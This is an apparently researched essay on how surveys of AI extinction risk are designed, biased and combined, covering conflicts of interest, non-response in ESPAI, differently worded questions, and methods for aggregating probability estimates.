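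An effect of 1.26 can be applied to the share of people who give a high probability, though not directly to the probability itself. In the latest ESPAI, 51% of researchers put extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Removing a bias of that size would change the share to about 40% if the bias had raised it, or 64% if the bias had lowered it. At least three quarters of the safety leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit gave 14% or more, so the share of them giving 10% or more was at least 1.47 times the researchers' share. A typical medical effect would therefore explain only part of the gap, but the effect in AI could be greater because a career or a large block of shares is worth far more than a consulting fee.

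Leaving out everyone with a conflict of interest would be a mistake. After a US law effectively removed such people from the FDA's committees, the members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up (Cooper and Riskind, 2019, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*). A survey of AI risk without company staff would likewise lose the people who have seen unreleased models.

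### Named statements and people who leave

If company staff hide their worries from employers, the estimates they give under their own names should be lower than the ones they give anonymously. Jacob Coxon says executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear.

The four named estimates from 2026 are all at or above ESPAI's anonymous median of 10%, even though ESPAI's question covers a broader outcome. Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Hubinger put it above 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

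This doesn't show that people are franker under their own names, because worried staff are more likely to speak up, and the people who spoke up are not the same people who answered ESPAI. A fair test would promise anonymity to half of a random sample of staff and tell the other half that their names would appear beside their answers. The organiser would also have to count refusals, because the most cautious people in the named half might not answer.

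Another possible test of whether the warnings are marketing is whether people keep making them after they resign and no longer have a product to sell. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, and three months later Zeteo quoted him as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the concern common among her peers. This counts somewhat against marketing as the main explanation, though former staff may still own shares.

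It is harder to tell whether employment keeps estimates down. Irving's 50% is higher than the figures Nanda and Hubinger gave while still employed, but Williams gave 70% while working at OpenAI. People can also leave because they are already worried. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, so researchers can't conclude from his opinions after leaving that his job had suppressed them. They would need private estimates from the same people before and after they left, along with estimates from colleagues who stayed.

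### The organisers' interests

Survey organisers choose the questions, and they have interests too. AI Impacts, which organises ESPAI, has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which have both supported work on extinction risk. Critics told Scientific American that these connections may have influenced how ESPAI asks about that risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task.

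In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money, around $100,000, goes to paying respondents so that people reply regardless of their views on the subject. She argues that it would be odd to pay for a less biased sample and then bias the results on purpose. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

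Her reply is a convincing defence against a charge of dishonesty, because the payments are costly and someone who wanted an alarming result could get one for less. But the payments can only improve the sample, and Dietterich's complaint is about the questions. Easy funding is also a weaker defence than it seems, because organisers who already share their funders' concerns may choose the same questions without any pressure.

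In medicine, a sponsor's influence can be hard to find in a study's methods. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reports that studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and that the usual checks for bias could not explain the difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, so readers of a survey should look at its tables before accepting its summary.

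Mixed funding may reduce bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that, among highly cited trials, 92% of those with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that had both industry and other funding. The two kinds of trial may have tested different treatments, so funding may not explain the difference.

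Other organisers besides AI Impacts also have a stake. Bensinger worked at MIRI when he surveyed safety researchers, Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, and the 2023 poll of engineers came from an investment firm, which may prefer a reassuring answer. To reduce this bias, a worried organiser and a sceptical one could write a questionnaire together and publish it before anyone answers. If they can't agree on a wording, they can give each version to a random half of the sample.

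### What a survey can do

An organiser should keep names separate from answers and tell respondents who will see what. Questions about employers and money can still make someone identifiable. For example, a company may have only one senior alignment researcher with a given background, whom colleagues could recognise in a detailed table. The organiser can avoid this by using broad categories and not publishing results for groups of fewer than about ten people.

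Optional disclosure of conflicts of interest works badly. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found conflicts for 135 of their 254 authors, but only one guideline included a statement about them. A survey should therefore ask every respondent who pays their salary, whether they own shares or options in an AI company, and whether any of their funding comes from an organisation that works to reduce extinction risk. For published researchers, the organiser can check some answers against the employers and funders named in their papers.

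Surveys should then break down their results by employer and funding source. The comparisons should include people in similar jobs, such as engineers with and without company shares, or safety researchers on university salaries and those on grants from funders worried about AI risk. A gap between their estimates wouldn't prove that money changed anyone's answer, since people may choose employers and funders who share their views. But if a large survey found almost no gap, critics would have a much weaker case for dismissing a group's estimate because of who pays its members.

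## Who is invited and who replies

Only some of the people in a chosen group will answer a survey. Tens of thousands of people count as published AI researchers, but the latest ESPAI results come from 1,580 of them. An organiser can usually say who wasn't invited, but finding out what people who ignored the invitation think is much harder.

### Four ways to draw up the list

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from specific venues. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work, so about 85% of the people listed could have received the invitation.

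Surveying researchers who published at selected venues omits engineers who never publish, staff of companies that have stopped publishing, and researchers who publish elsewhere, such as at FAccT and AIES, the two AI ethics conferences Margaret Mitchell gave as examples. Grace and colleagues checked whether the choice of venues matters. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in earlier rounds, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. But the four new venues were also technical, so this comparison doesn't show how researchers who publish at ethics conferences would answer.

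A list of authors also leaves out people who stayed away from AI because they doubted it would achieve much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on estimates of extinction risk is unclear, because these researchers may expect powerful systems sooner, which would raise their estimates, or expect the systems to be beneficial, which would lower them.

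When organisers pick a panel themselves, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for LEAP, they can include economists and policy specialists who wouldn't appear on any machine learning conference's list. But they miss people they haven't heard of or don't rate highly, and outsiders can't tell who those people are. Panels can also have misleadingly high response rates, because someone who dislikes the subject may refuse to join, and the response rate for a given survey counts only members.

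Palisade's interviews with AI company staff show how much hand-picking respondents can skew a sample. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that the people who agreed to talk were mainly those with something to say, and that safety team members are overrepresented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and has released 12 so far, only one of them with a former Anthropic employee.

Conferences bring many suitable respondents together in one place, but who attends depends on the event's subject. The Harvard audience whose median estimate was ten times the researchers' had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey about research methods in AI safety and ethics, recruited attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI and the survey organisers' own contacts. The organisers acknowledge that they reached too few industry researchers and too few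 people outside rich Western countries. Recruiting at conferences can easily miss people who can't pay for travel or whose employers won't.

The loosest way to recruit respondents is to publish a link and let people pass it on. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public's views on AI with those of people who develop it. The organisers posted their survey on Reddit and SurveySwap and encouraged respondents to share it. More than half of the respondents were millennials, and very few were baby boomers. Because anyone can open such a link, the organisers checked the timing of the answers for signs of automated replies and found none.

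*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, points out that open links also make it impossible to calculate a response rate. No one knows how many people saw the invitation, and there is no list of non-respondents to investigate. This would matter more in a survey on extinction, because people who care about the subject would be most likely to forward the link, often to friends who agree with them. An open link may be the only affordable way to reach applied practitioners, but its results shouldn't appear beside ESPAI's as if they were the same kind of evidence.

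### What a 10% response rate leaves open

Suppose an organiser wants to know what share of all the invited researchers would put the risk at 10% or more. The answer combines two groups:

true share = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

*r* is the response rate, *s* is the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, and *q* is the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The survey measures *r* and *s*, but not *q*.

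Portfolio reports a 10% response rate for the 2024 ESPAI, and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Those respondents make up 5.1% of everyone invited (0.10 × 51%). The share of all invitees who would give such a high answer could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if no non-respondent would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the non-respondents.

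The range is as wide as the share of people who didn't reply, here 90 points. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if still only 10% replied. The 2.5-point margin of error for 1,489 answers accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled. The median has no useful range, because it would be 0% if every non-respondent had answered 0%.

The response rate is uncertain because AI Impacts removed 472 respondents it had invited by mistake and doesn't know how many non-respondents were also invited by mistake. If none were, the rate was about 8%, and the range is 4% to 96%.

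Both ends of the range are far-fetched. A true share of 5% would require that none of the nearly 18,000 researchers who didn't reply puts the risk at 10% or more. It is more useful to ask how many times more likely worried researchers were to reply than others. The table starts from the 51% in 2024 and shows what the true share would be for several values of this ratio.

| Chance that a worried researcher replied, compared with the others | True share giving 10% or more |
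|---|---|
| Three times as high | 26% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| One and a half times as high | 41% |
| The same | 51% |
| Two thirds as high | 61% |
| Half as high | 68% |

Safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation about the 2023 round in a forum discussion of the results (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*). He thought a threefold difference was implausibly large and would have been surprised by a twofold one. He expected a factor closer to 1.5, in either direction, because the largest differences in response between demographic groups were about that size. Applying that factor to the 2024 figures would put the true share between 41% and 61%.

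That range is a reasonable guess, but the comparison with demographic groups only weakly supports it. Working at a company may affect how much time somebody has for surveys, but it is a poor indicator of how strongly they feel about this one.

### The evidence about non-respondents in 2023

AI Impacts has published more about non-respondents to its 2023 survey than most survey organisers do. On the survey's general question about the risk, 47% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Each piece of evidence about non-respondents limits how much one kind of bias could have changed that figure.

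The vague invitation didn't mention risk. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, about 15,200 never opened the survey. Most of them had no reason to expect questions about extinction, so few can have stayed away because of those questions.

Some recipients could still have guessed the topic, because the emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace says that in 2022 she tried different combinations of institutions and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The vague wording also can't prevent a broader bias, since a researcher who thinks all talk about the future of AI is hype can delete an email just because it mentions "the future of AI progress".

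Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages of questions, and the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all 492 would have put the risk below 10%, counting them would lower the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more only from 47% to 40%.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so sceptics giving up halfway can't have biased the result much. If the 5% who didn't finish were also all unworried, the two groups together would lower the share to about 38%. Grace also argues that if many people objected to questions about extinction, more of them would have quit when they reached one. That is some evidence, but a person who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and is about to earn $50 may finish it despite disliking the questions. Neither argument applies to 2022, when only 73% of respondents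 finished.

For the people who never replied, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, chosen at random. They found several differences:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher.
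- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, so their lower response rate may have raised the estimate of the risk. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited. If the share putting the risk at 10% or more were 20 points lower among women than among men, correcting for this would change the total by less than one point. The correction for industry could be somewhat larger, at just under two points if company researchers made up a quarter of the non-respondents and differed from academics by 20 points.

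The lower response from Asia probably biased the result the other way, because respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of the risk. The size of this effect is unclear, partly because AI Impacts describes the group inconsistently. The paper applies the 84% figure to people in Asia, but the FAQ applies it to people who took their undergraduate degrees there.

Mitchell told Scientific American that she had ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually reply when strangers email her asking for more work, and that she suspected junior people were more likely to answer. The citation figures suggest that she was right. But seniority made little difference to the probability that respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, so having fewer senior respondents probably didn't change the headline figure much.

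These checks rule out a large bias from differences in sex, region, seniority or workplace alone, but they can't detect bias within those groups. Two men at the same university with the same number of citations look identical in public records, even if one is worried about AI and replied while the other thinks the subject is nonsense and didn't.

AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and Grace says a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. But about a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject, and even if all of them put the risk at 10% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 47% to 41%.

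A shortage of sceptics would be harder to spot, because people can dismiss the whole subject without having thought much about it. AI Impacts tried to learn about them in 2024 by adding a link where people could explain why they were declining. Only 12 of those who didn't take the survey did so. Two gave reasons that included not wanting to help research that might slow AI down or draw attention away from what they saw as systemic problems.

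If one in six non-respondents in 2024 had refused for such reasons and would have put the risk below 10%, while the rest resembled the respondents, the true share putting it at 10% or more would be 43% instead of 51%. But the 12 people who explained their refusal are an even more selective sample than the survey's respondents.

### The critics

Such a survey can lose sceptics like Thomas Dietterich. He read the 2023 questions, thought that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that this was also true in previous years, so he already knew the survey, and the vague invitation couldn't have hidden the subject from him. He is only one person, but his refusal clearly had to do with his opinions.

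He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and they don't have to justify their numbers. A higher response rate wouldn't solve this problem.

Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, but his opinion is in the data. One of his complaints was that the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI systems could do or when they would exist. If he and other sceptics with the same regrets ignore later invitations, each round will include fewer of them. This bias could grow as the survey becomes better known, even if the invitation never changes.

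This makes the trend between rounds harder to interpret. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51% across all three direct questions. Researchers may have become more worried, but the same rise would appear with no change of opinion if worried researchers had become about a fifth more likely to reply, relative to everyone else.

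A reader in the forum discussion that Christiano joined was more critical of the response rate. The reader pointed out that leading medical journals ask for rates above 60%, and thought non-response bias was especially likely on such a contentious subject. Grace and colleagues say that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

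A normal response rate doesn't protect a survey against bias. It shows only that the organisers were about as successful as others at getting replies. Even a 60% response rate wouldn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If 60% of the researchers invited in 2024 had replied, and 51% of those had put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

How much the 2023 survey should change someone's view of what AI researchers think depends on the view they started with, so the reader went too far in concluding that it should hardly change anyone's. If only one researcher in ten puts the risk at 10% or more, worried researchers would need to have been about eight times as likely as the others to answer the survey, and nothing in the evidence suggests a difference that large. Someone who believed the share was one in ten therefore has much more reason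 to change their mind than someone who believed it was about a third.

The reader doubted the results partly because a computer science professor had said they didn't match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. That impression is some evidence, but the professor's friends and colleagues are also a sample, and probably a less representative one than the survey's.

### Tests that would settle more

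The most direct test would be to get nearly everyone in a small random group to answer. The forum critic suggested inviting about 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. In the FAQ, she still lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

An organiser could offer $500 to 400 researchers chosen at random from the full list, and telephone those who don't reply. If 60% answered, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 it would cost to pay every 2023 respondent $50. If 44% of these 240 people put the risk at 10% or more, the formula would give a range of 26% to 66% for the true share, before allowing about six points either way for sampling error. That is less than half as wide as the range for 2024. The organiser could also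 compare the 44% with the figure among people who received the ordinary offer, to see whether the extra money had brought in researchers who were less worried. Nobody knows whether $500 would persuade 60% of them to answer. It would be better to choose the 400 at the start than to raise the payment for people who refuse, since researchers might learn to wait for the higher offer.

Some other tests would be cheaper:

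- Tell a random half of the people invited that the survey includes questions about catastrophic risk. If their answers resemble those of the other half, knowing the subject doesn't have much influence on who replies.
- Compare people who answered the first email with those who needed several reminders. In 2022, the first email got a response of 8% to 9%, and reminders raised the total to about 17%, so each group would be large. If the late repliers were less worried, the people who never replied might be less worried still.
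- Send non-respondents a version that takes one minute. Someone too busy for a 16-minute survey may answer one question. A random group should get the short version from the beginning, because people may give different answers when they haven't just worked through a long questionnaire about AI.
- Check how many respondents and non-respondents have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts already looks people up to compare their jobs and citations, and signatures would give it a rough measure of opinion for people who never answer. Most researchers sign nothing, so a similar rate in the two groups would be only weak reassurance, but a rate three times as high among respondents would be a clear warning.

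## Comparing and combining the groups' estimates

The table below gives the latest available estimate for each group. It has no row for staff of frontier companies, because nobody appears to have published a representative survey of them. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Date | Respondents | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | Dec 2024 | part of 1,489 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 10% | 18.3% |
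| Engineers (Amplify poll) | 2023 | 841 | "Doom", undefined | none | between 1% and 50% | – |
| AI safety leaders (Summit survey) | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Philosophers reviewing Carlsmith | by 2023 | 4 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2012 | 43 | Existential catastrophe, if human-level machines exist | none | – | 18% |
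| AI experts (2022 tournament) | 2022 | part of 80 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters (2022 tournament) | 2022 | 89 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Mixed experts (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | panel of 339 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% | – |
| College graduates | 2022 | – | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on format | – |
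| Language models | 2026 | 241 | Same as ESPAI | none | 10.0% | – |

### Which gaps could come from the question

The safety leaders' median is higher than the researchers', but the safety leaders were asked about extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP experts about catastrophes from AI and from any cause. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk of catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Two thirds of the safety leaders' 25% would be about 17%. Safety leaders would probably attribute more than two thirds of the risk to AI, and their question had a deadline, which should have lowered their answers. So differences between the questions probably explain only part of the gap.

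The gap between researchers and superforecasters is much larger, at 10% against 0.38%, but differences between the questions could explain all of it. Superforecasters estimated only the chance of extinction before 2100. Someone could consistently give that a 0.38% chance and give a nearly 10% chance to humanity permanently losing power or dying out later. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 debate, most of them superforecasters, similarly gave a far higher probability to a broader set of outcomes over a longer period.

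The superforecasters' estimate was also one-eighth of the AI experts' estimate in the same tournament. Both groups answered the same question, so that gap must come from differences between the respondents.

The LEAP and ESPAI questions each count outcomes that the other excludes. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors in control would count only under LEAP's question, while a permanent loss of power in which few people died would count only under ESPAI's. LEAP's lower median therefore doesn't show that its experts are less worried than ESPAI's researchers.

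The engineers' answers can't be compared with anyone's, because Amplify left "doom" undefined.

The philosophy conference's mean of 18% is almost the same as the researchers' mean, probably by coincidence. The conference respondents answered twelve years earlier and had to assume that human-level machines would exist, which should have raised their estimates. Carlsmith's four philosophers considered only one route to catastrophe, and only up to 2070, so their lower figures are not evidence that philosophers worry less than researchers.

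Of all the respondents in the table, only the language models answered the same question as the researchers.

### Changing the question and changing the people

Some survey organisers have asked one kind of respondent different questions, and others have asked different groups the same question. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the question and the choice of respondents each affect the estimate.

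| What changed | Who answered | Higher and lower answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm: 50 deaths or $100 billion, or 10% of humanity, by 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% and 2% | 31 |
| Assumed AI progress: rapid or slow | LEAP experts | 10% and 2% | 5 |
| Outcome and deadline | Sceptics in the 2023 debate | 30% and 0.12% | 250 |
| Answer format and examples | College graduates | 5% and 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
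| People | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| People | Highest and lowest of Müller and Bostrom's groups (means) | 24% and 6% | 4 |
| People | Superforecasters and the public on the smaller LEAP harm | 70% and 35% | 2 |

The largest ratios come from changes in the question. For the first three rows, this is mostly appropriate, because a disaster that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million. Estimates for different outcomes therefore don't belong in one ranking, but these ratios aren't evidence that the respondents are unreliable.

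The college graduates' answers are more troubling, because the event was the same and only the presentation changed. In an experiment connected with the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, one-fiftieth of the lightning probability.

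Katja Grace doubts that this undermines ESPAI. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers meant tiny probabilities too. As far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. She adds that if comparing extinction with other rare events led people to give tiny probabilities, those who have thought most about advanced AI should give lower estimates, but in ESPAI they give similar or slightly higher ones.

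Her argument about whole numbers is a good reply to the claim that people hold a tiny probability in mind and round it badly, but it is less effective if they have no settled probability. A percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 100, and an example about lightning suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands, so people may choose a number that fits. If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million represents what they believe. Her point about people who have thought a lot about AI is also weaker than it looks, because worry may have led them to think about it.

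The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the result can't show which change mattered. An organiser could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to four groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X" form, with one group in each pair seeing examples. A fifth group could see examples of more common events, such as those with a 1-in-20 chance. If its answers rose towards 5%, respondents would be basing their answers largely on the examples. The test should include researchers as well as members of the public, since people who use probabilities at work may be harder to sway.

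ESPAI's own random variations had much smaller effects. But all of its extinction questions asked for percentages, so they couldn't have revealed the kind of effect seen among the college graduates.

### A catastrophe smaller than a hurricane

The most alarming recent figures from a large panel come from a question with a very low threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years.

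The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10% if organisations took practical precautions.

For the Delphi panel, harm counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have met this definition, since it did more than $100 billion of damage. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%, about a seventieth of the Delphi panel's highest figure. The difference in thresholds is probably the main reason for the gap, because both panels mix several professions and were looking ahead to 2030, although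 the panels differ and one figure is a median and the other a mean.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. The experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk, and the thresholds may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million. A small change in the definitions could also have moved some risks across the 10% line.

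Readers also can't combine the 24 risks as if they were independent, because some of them overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon could come under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the combined figure would count some disasters twice. If 18 of the risks each had a 10% chance, this method would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The study was meant to help people decide which risks to work on first, and it is useful for that, but its percentages don't belong in a table of extinction estimates.

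### Greatest worry and probability

University College London ran a larger survey that seems to contradict ESPAI's 10% median. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 authors of recent papers on AI and related subjects. They analysed 4,260 replies. (They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The 4% that AI Impacts quotes matches the replies they analysed.)

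They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The team then sorted 3,718 answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

A group's median estimate of extinction risk can be 10% even if few of its members name existential risk as their greatest worry. Suppose every respondent thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and is already flooding elections with false information. They could all name misinformation as their greatest worry. ESPAI's respondents showed a milder version of this pattern, since Portfolio reports that far more of them were seriously concerned about false information than about a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

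The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned people losing their agency. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the three together would make up 8.4%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team's main coder acknowledges that a larger group worried about control, although the article's subtitle is "Our survey suggests not".

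The result still matters for interpreting the probabilities. About a quarter of ESPAI's respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 25% or more. If that opinion were as common in the London sample, more than 3% to 8% of answers would probably mention the risk. The samples differ, and some people may name the problem they can do most about. But the low share is consistent with the suspicion that many researchers enter a number like 10% without holding a belief that affects how they think about their work.

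O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such numbers at all. They argue that surveys like ESPAI treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that probabilities "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". Respondents also can't reject the organisers' framing of the subject. Karanam says the value of the London answers was "not in their predictive power" but in what they showed about how people close to the technology see its risks.

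Their criticism applies to a median quoted alone, but much less to a full set of answers, which shows how widely people disagree. Answers to an open question can also leave out how likely respondents think extinction is. A researcher who names misinformation might think extinction impossible or might put it at 30%, and a government deciding how much delay to accept needs to know which. ESPAI's numbers can also serve Karanam's purpose, as evidence of what researchers think rather than as a forecast.

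O'Donovan and colleagues read too much into their result when they say that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but people who expect it don't obviously see AI as a normal technology. An organiser could avoid this dispute by asking the same people the open question first and then asking for a probability, so that the second question doesn't suggest an answer to the first.

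### Ways to combine answers

Anyone who needs a single number has to choose how to combine the answers, and that choice can matter as much as who was surveyed. Hanania gives the quartiles of the latest ESPAI as 1%, 10% and 25%, so three imaginary researchers with those answers can represent the sample. The table shows three ways to combine their answers, and what happens to each result when one answer changes or a fourth person joins.

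| Answers | Median | Mean | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 25% | 10% | 12% | 6.7% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 25% | 10% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 1%, 10%, 25%, 99.99% | 17.5% | 34% | 58% |

The median is barely affected by joke answers and typing errors, but it ignores the difference between an answer of 25% and one of 90% if both are above the median.

The argument for using the mean is that if one respondent is right and nobody can tell which, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers. But on ESPAI's figures, the most worried quarter of researchers must account for at least about half of the 18% mean.

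To average log-odds, the organiser turns each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, so 1%, 10% and 25% become odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 3. The organiser then averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back, which gives odds of about 1 to 14, or 6.7%. Changing an answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers this average substantially, as it should if the person has good reason to be so confident, but barely changes an ordinary average.

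But very confident answers about extinction are often the least well supported. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%. Adding one such answer to those of the three researchers raises the log-odds average from 6.7% to 58%. An answer of 0% is even worse. Its odds have no logarithm, and treating it as the limit of ever smaller answers makes the combined estimate zero whatever everyone else thinks. Roughly 5% or more of the researchers who answered ESPAI's general question in 2023 gave 0%. An organiser could replace those zeros with a small positive number, but the result depends on which number they choose. If 5% of people answered zero, replacing their answers with 0.1% would make the combined odds about 1.4 times as high as replacing them with 0.0001%. Log-odds averaging is therefore a poor choice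 for large surveys of people who rarely use probabilities.

Another approach gives more weight to respondents who do well on test questions. The best-known version is Roger Cooke's method. Experts answer questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range they think is 90% likely to contain the true value. Each expert gets one score for how close the share of their ranges containing the true value is to 90%, and another for how narrow the ranges are. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can drop anyone whose ranges are too unreliable.

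Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions by giving ranges that they are 90% sure contain the truth. The first expert's ranges contain it for 18 questions, and the second's for 10. If the second expert's ranges really had a 90% chance of being right, the probability of a result that bad would be less than 1 in 100,000. The second expert would get almost no weight, however famous they were.

When the method is applied to extinction, the test questions have to be about something else, and the choice of questions could decide the weights. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions, which would support equal weights and a combined estimate of 1.7% for extinction by AI. The superforecasters did worse on the questions about AI progress, so an organiser who used only those might give the AI experts three quarters of the weight, for a result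 of 2.3%. Neither choice is clearly wrong, and any weights would give a result between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

Testing each group on the premises it knows about would make more sense. Published researchers could forecast what AI systems will be able to do next year, while people who study regulation could forecast how governments will respond to accidents. The organiser should still combine people's final estimates, not their probabilities for each premise. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Each puts the chance that both premises are true at 9%, but averaging their probabilities for each premise first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%.

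### How the mix of people moves the result

The combined estimate also depends on how many people from each group are in the sample. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, so we can vary the mix of groups while keeping their answers the same. The groups' mean probabilities of an existential catastrophe ranged from 6% for the Greek AI association to 24% for the artificial general intelligence conferences.

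| How the groups count | Combined mean |
|---|---|
| By number of respondents | 17.0% |
| Equally | 14.0% |
| By number of people invited | 11.9% |
| Only the Greek association and the most-cited authors, by respondents | 7.1% |
| Only the two conference groups, by respondents | 21.8% |

Müller and Bostrom's published total is 18%. Rounding in the group figures can't quite explain the difference from 17.0%, so perhaps some people skipped the question.

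Weighting by respondents gives the highest of the three results that include everyone, because the most worried group, people from the artificial general intelligence conferences, was also the most likely to reply. They were 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting by invitations corrects for this, but it gives nearly half of the weight to the Greek association because it has about 250 members. Equal weights avoid both problems, but using them assumes that four groups chosen partly for convenience deserve the same influence.

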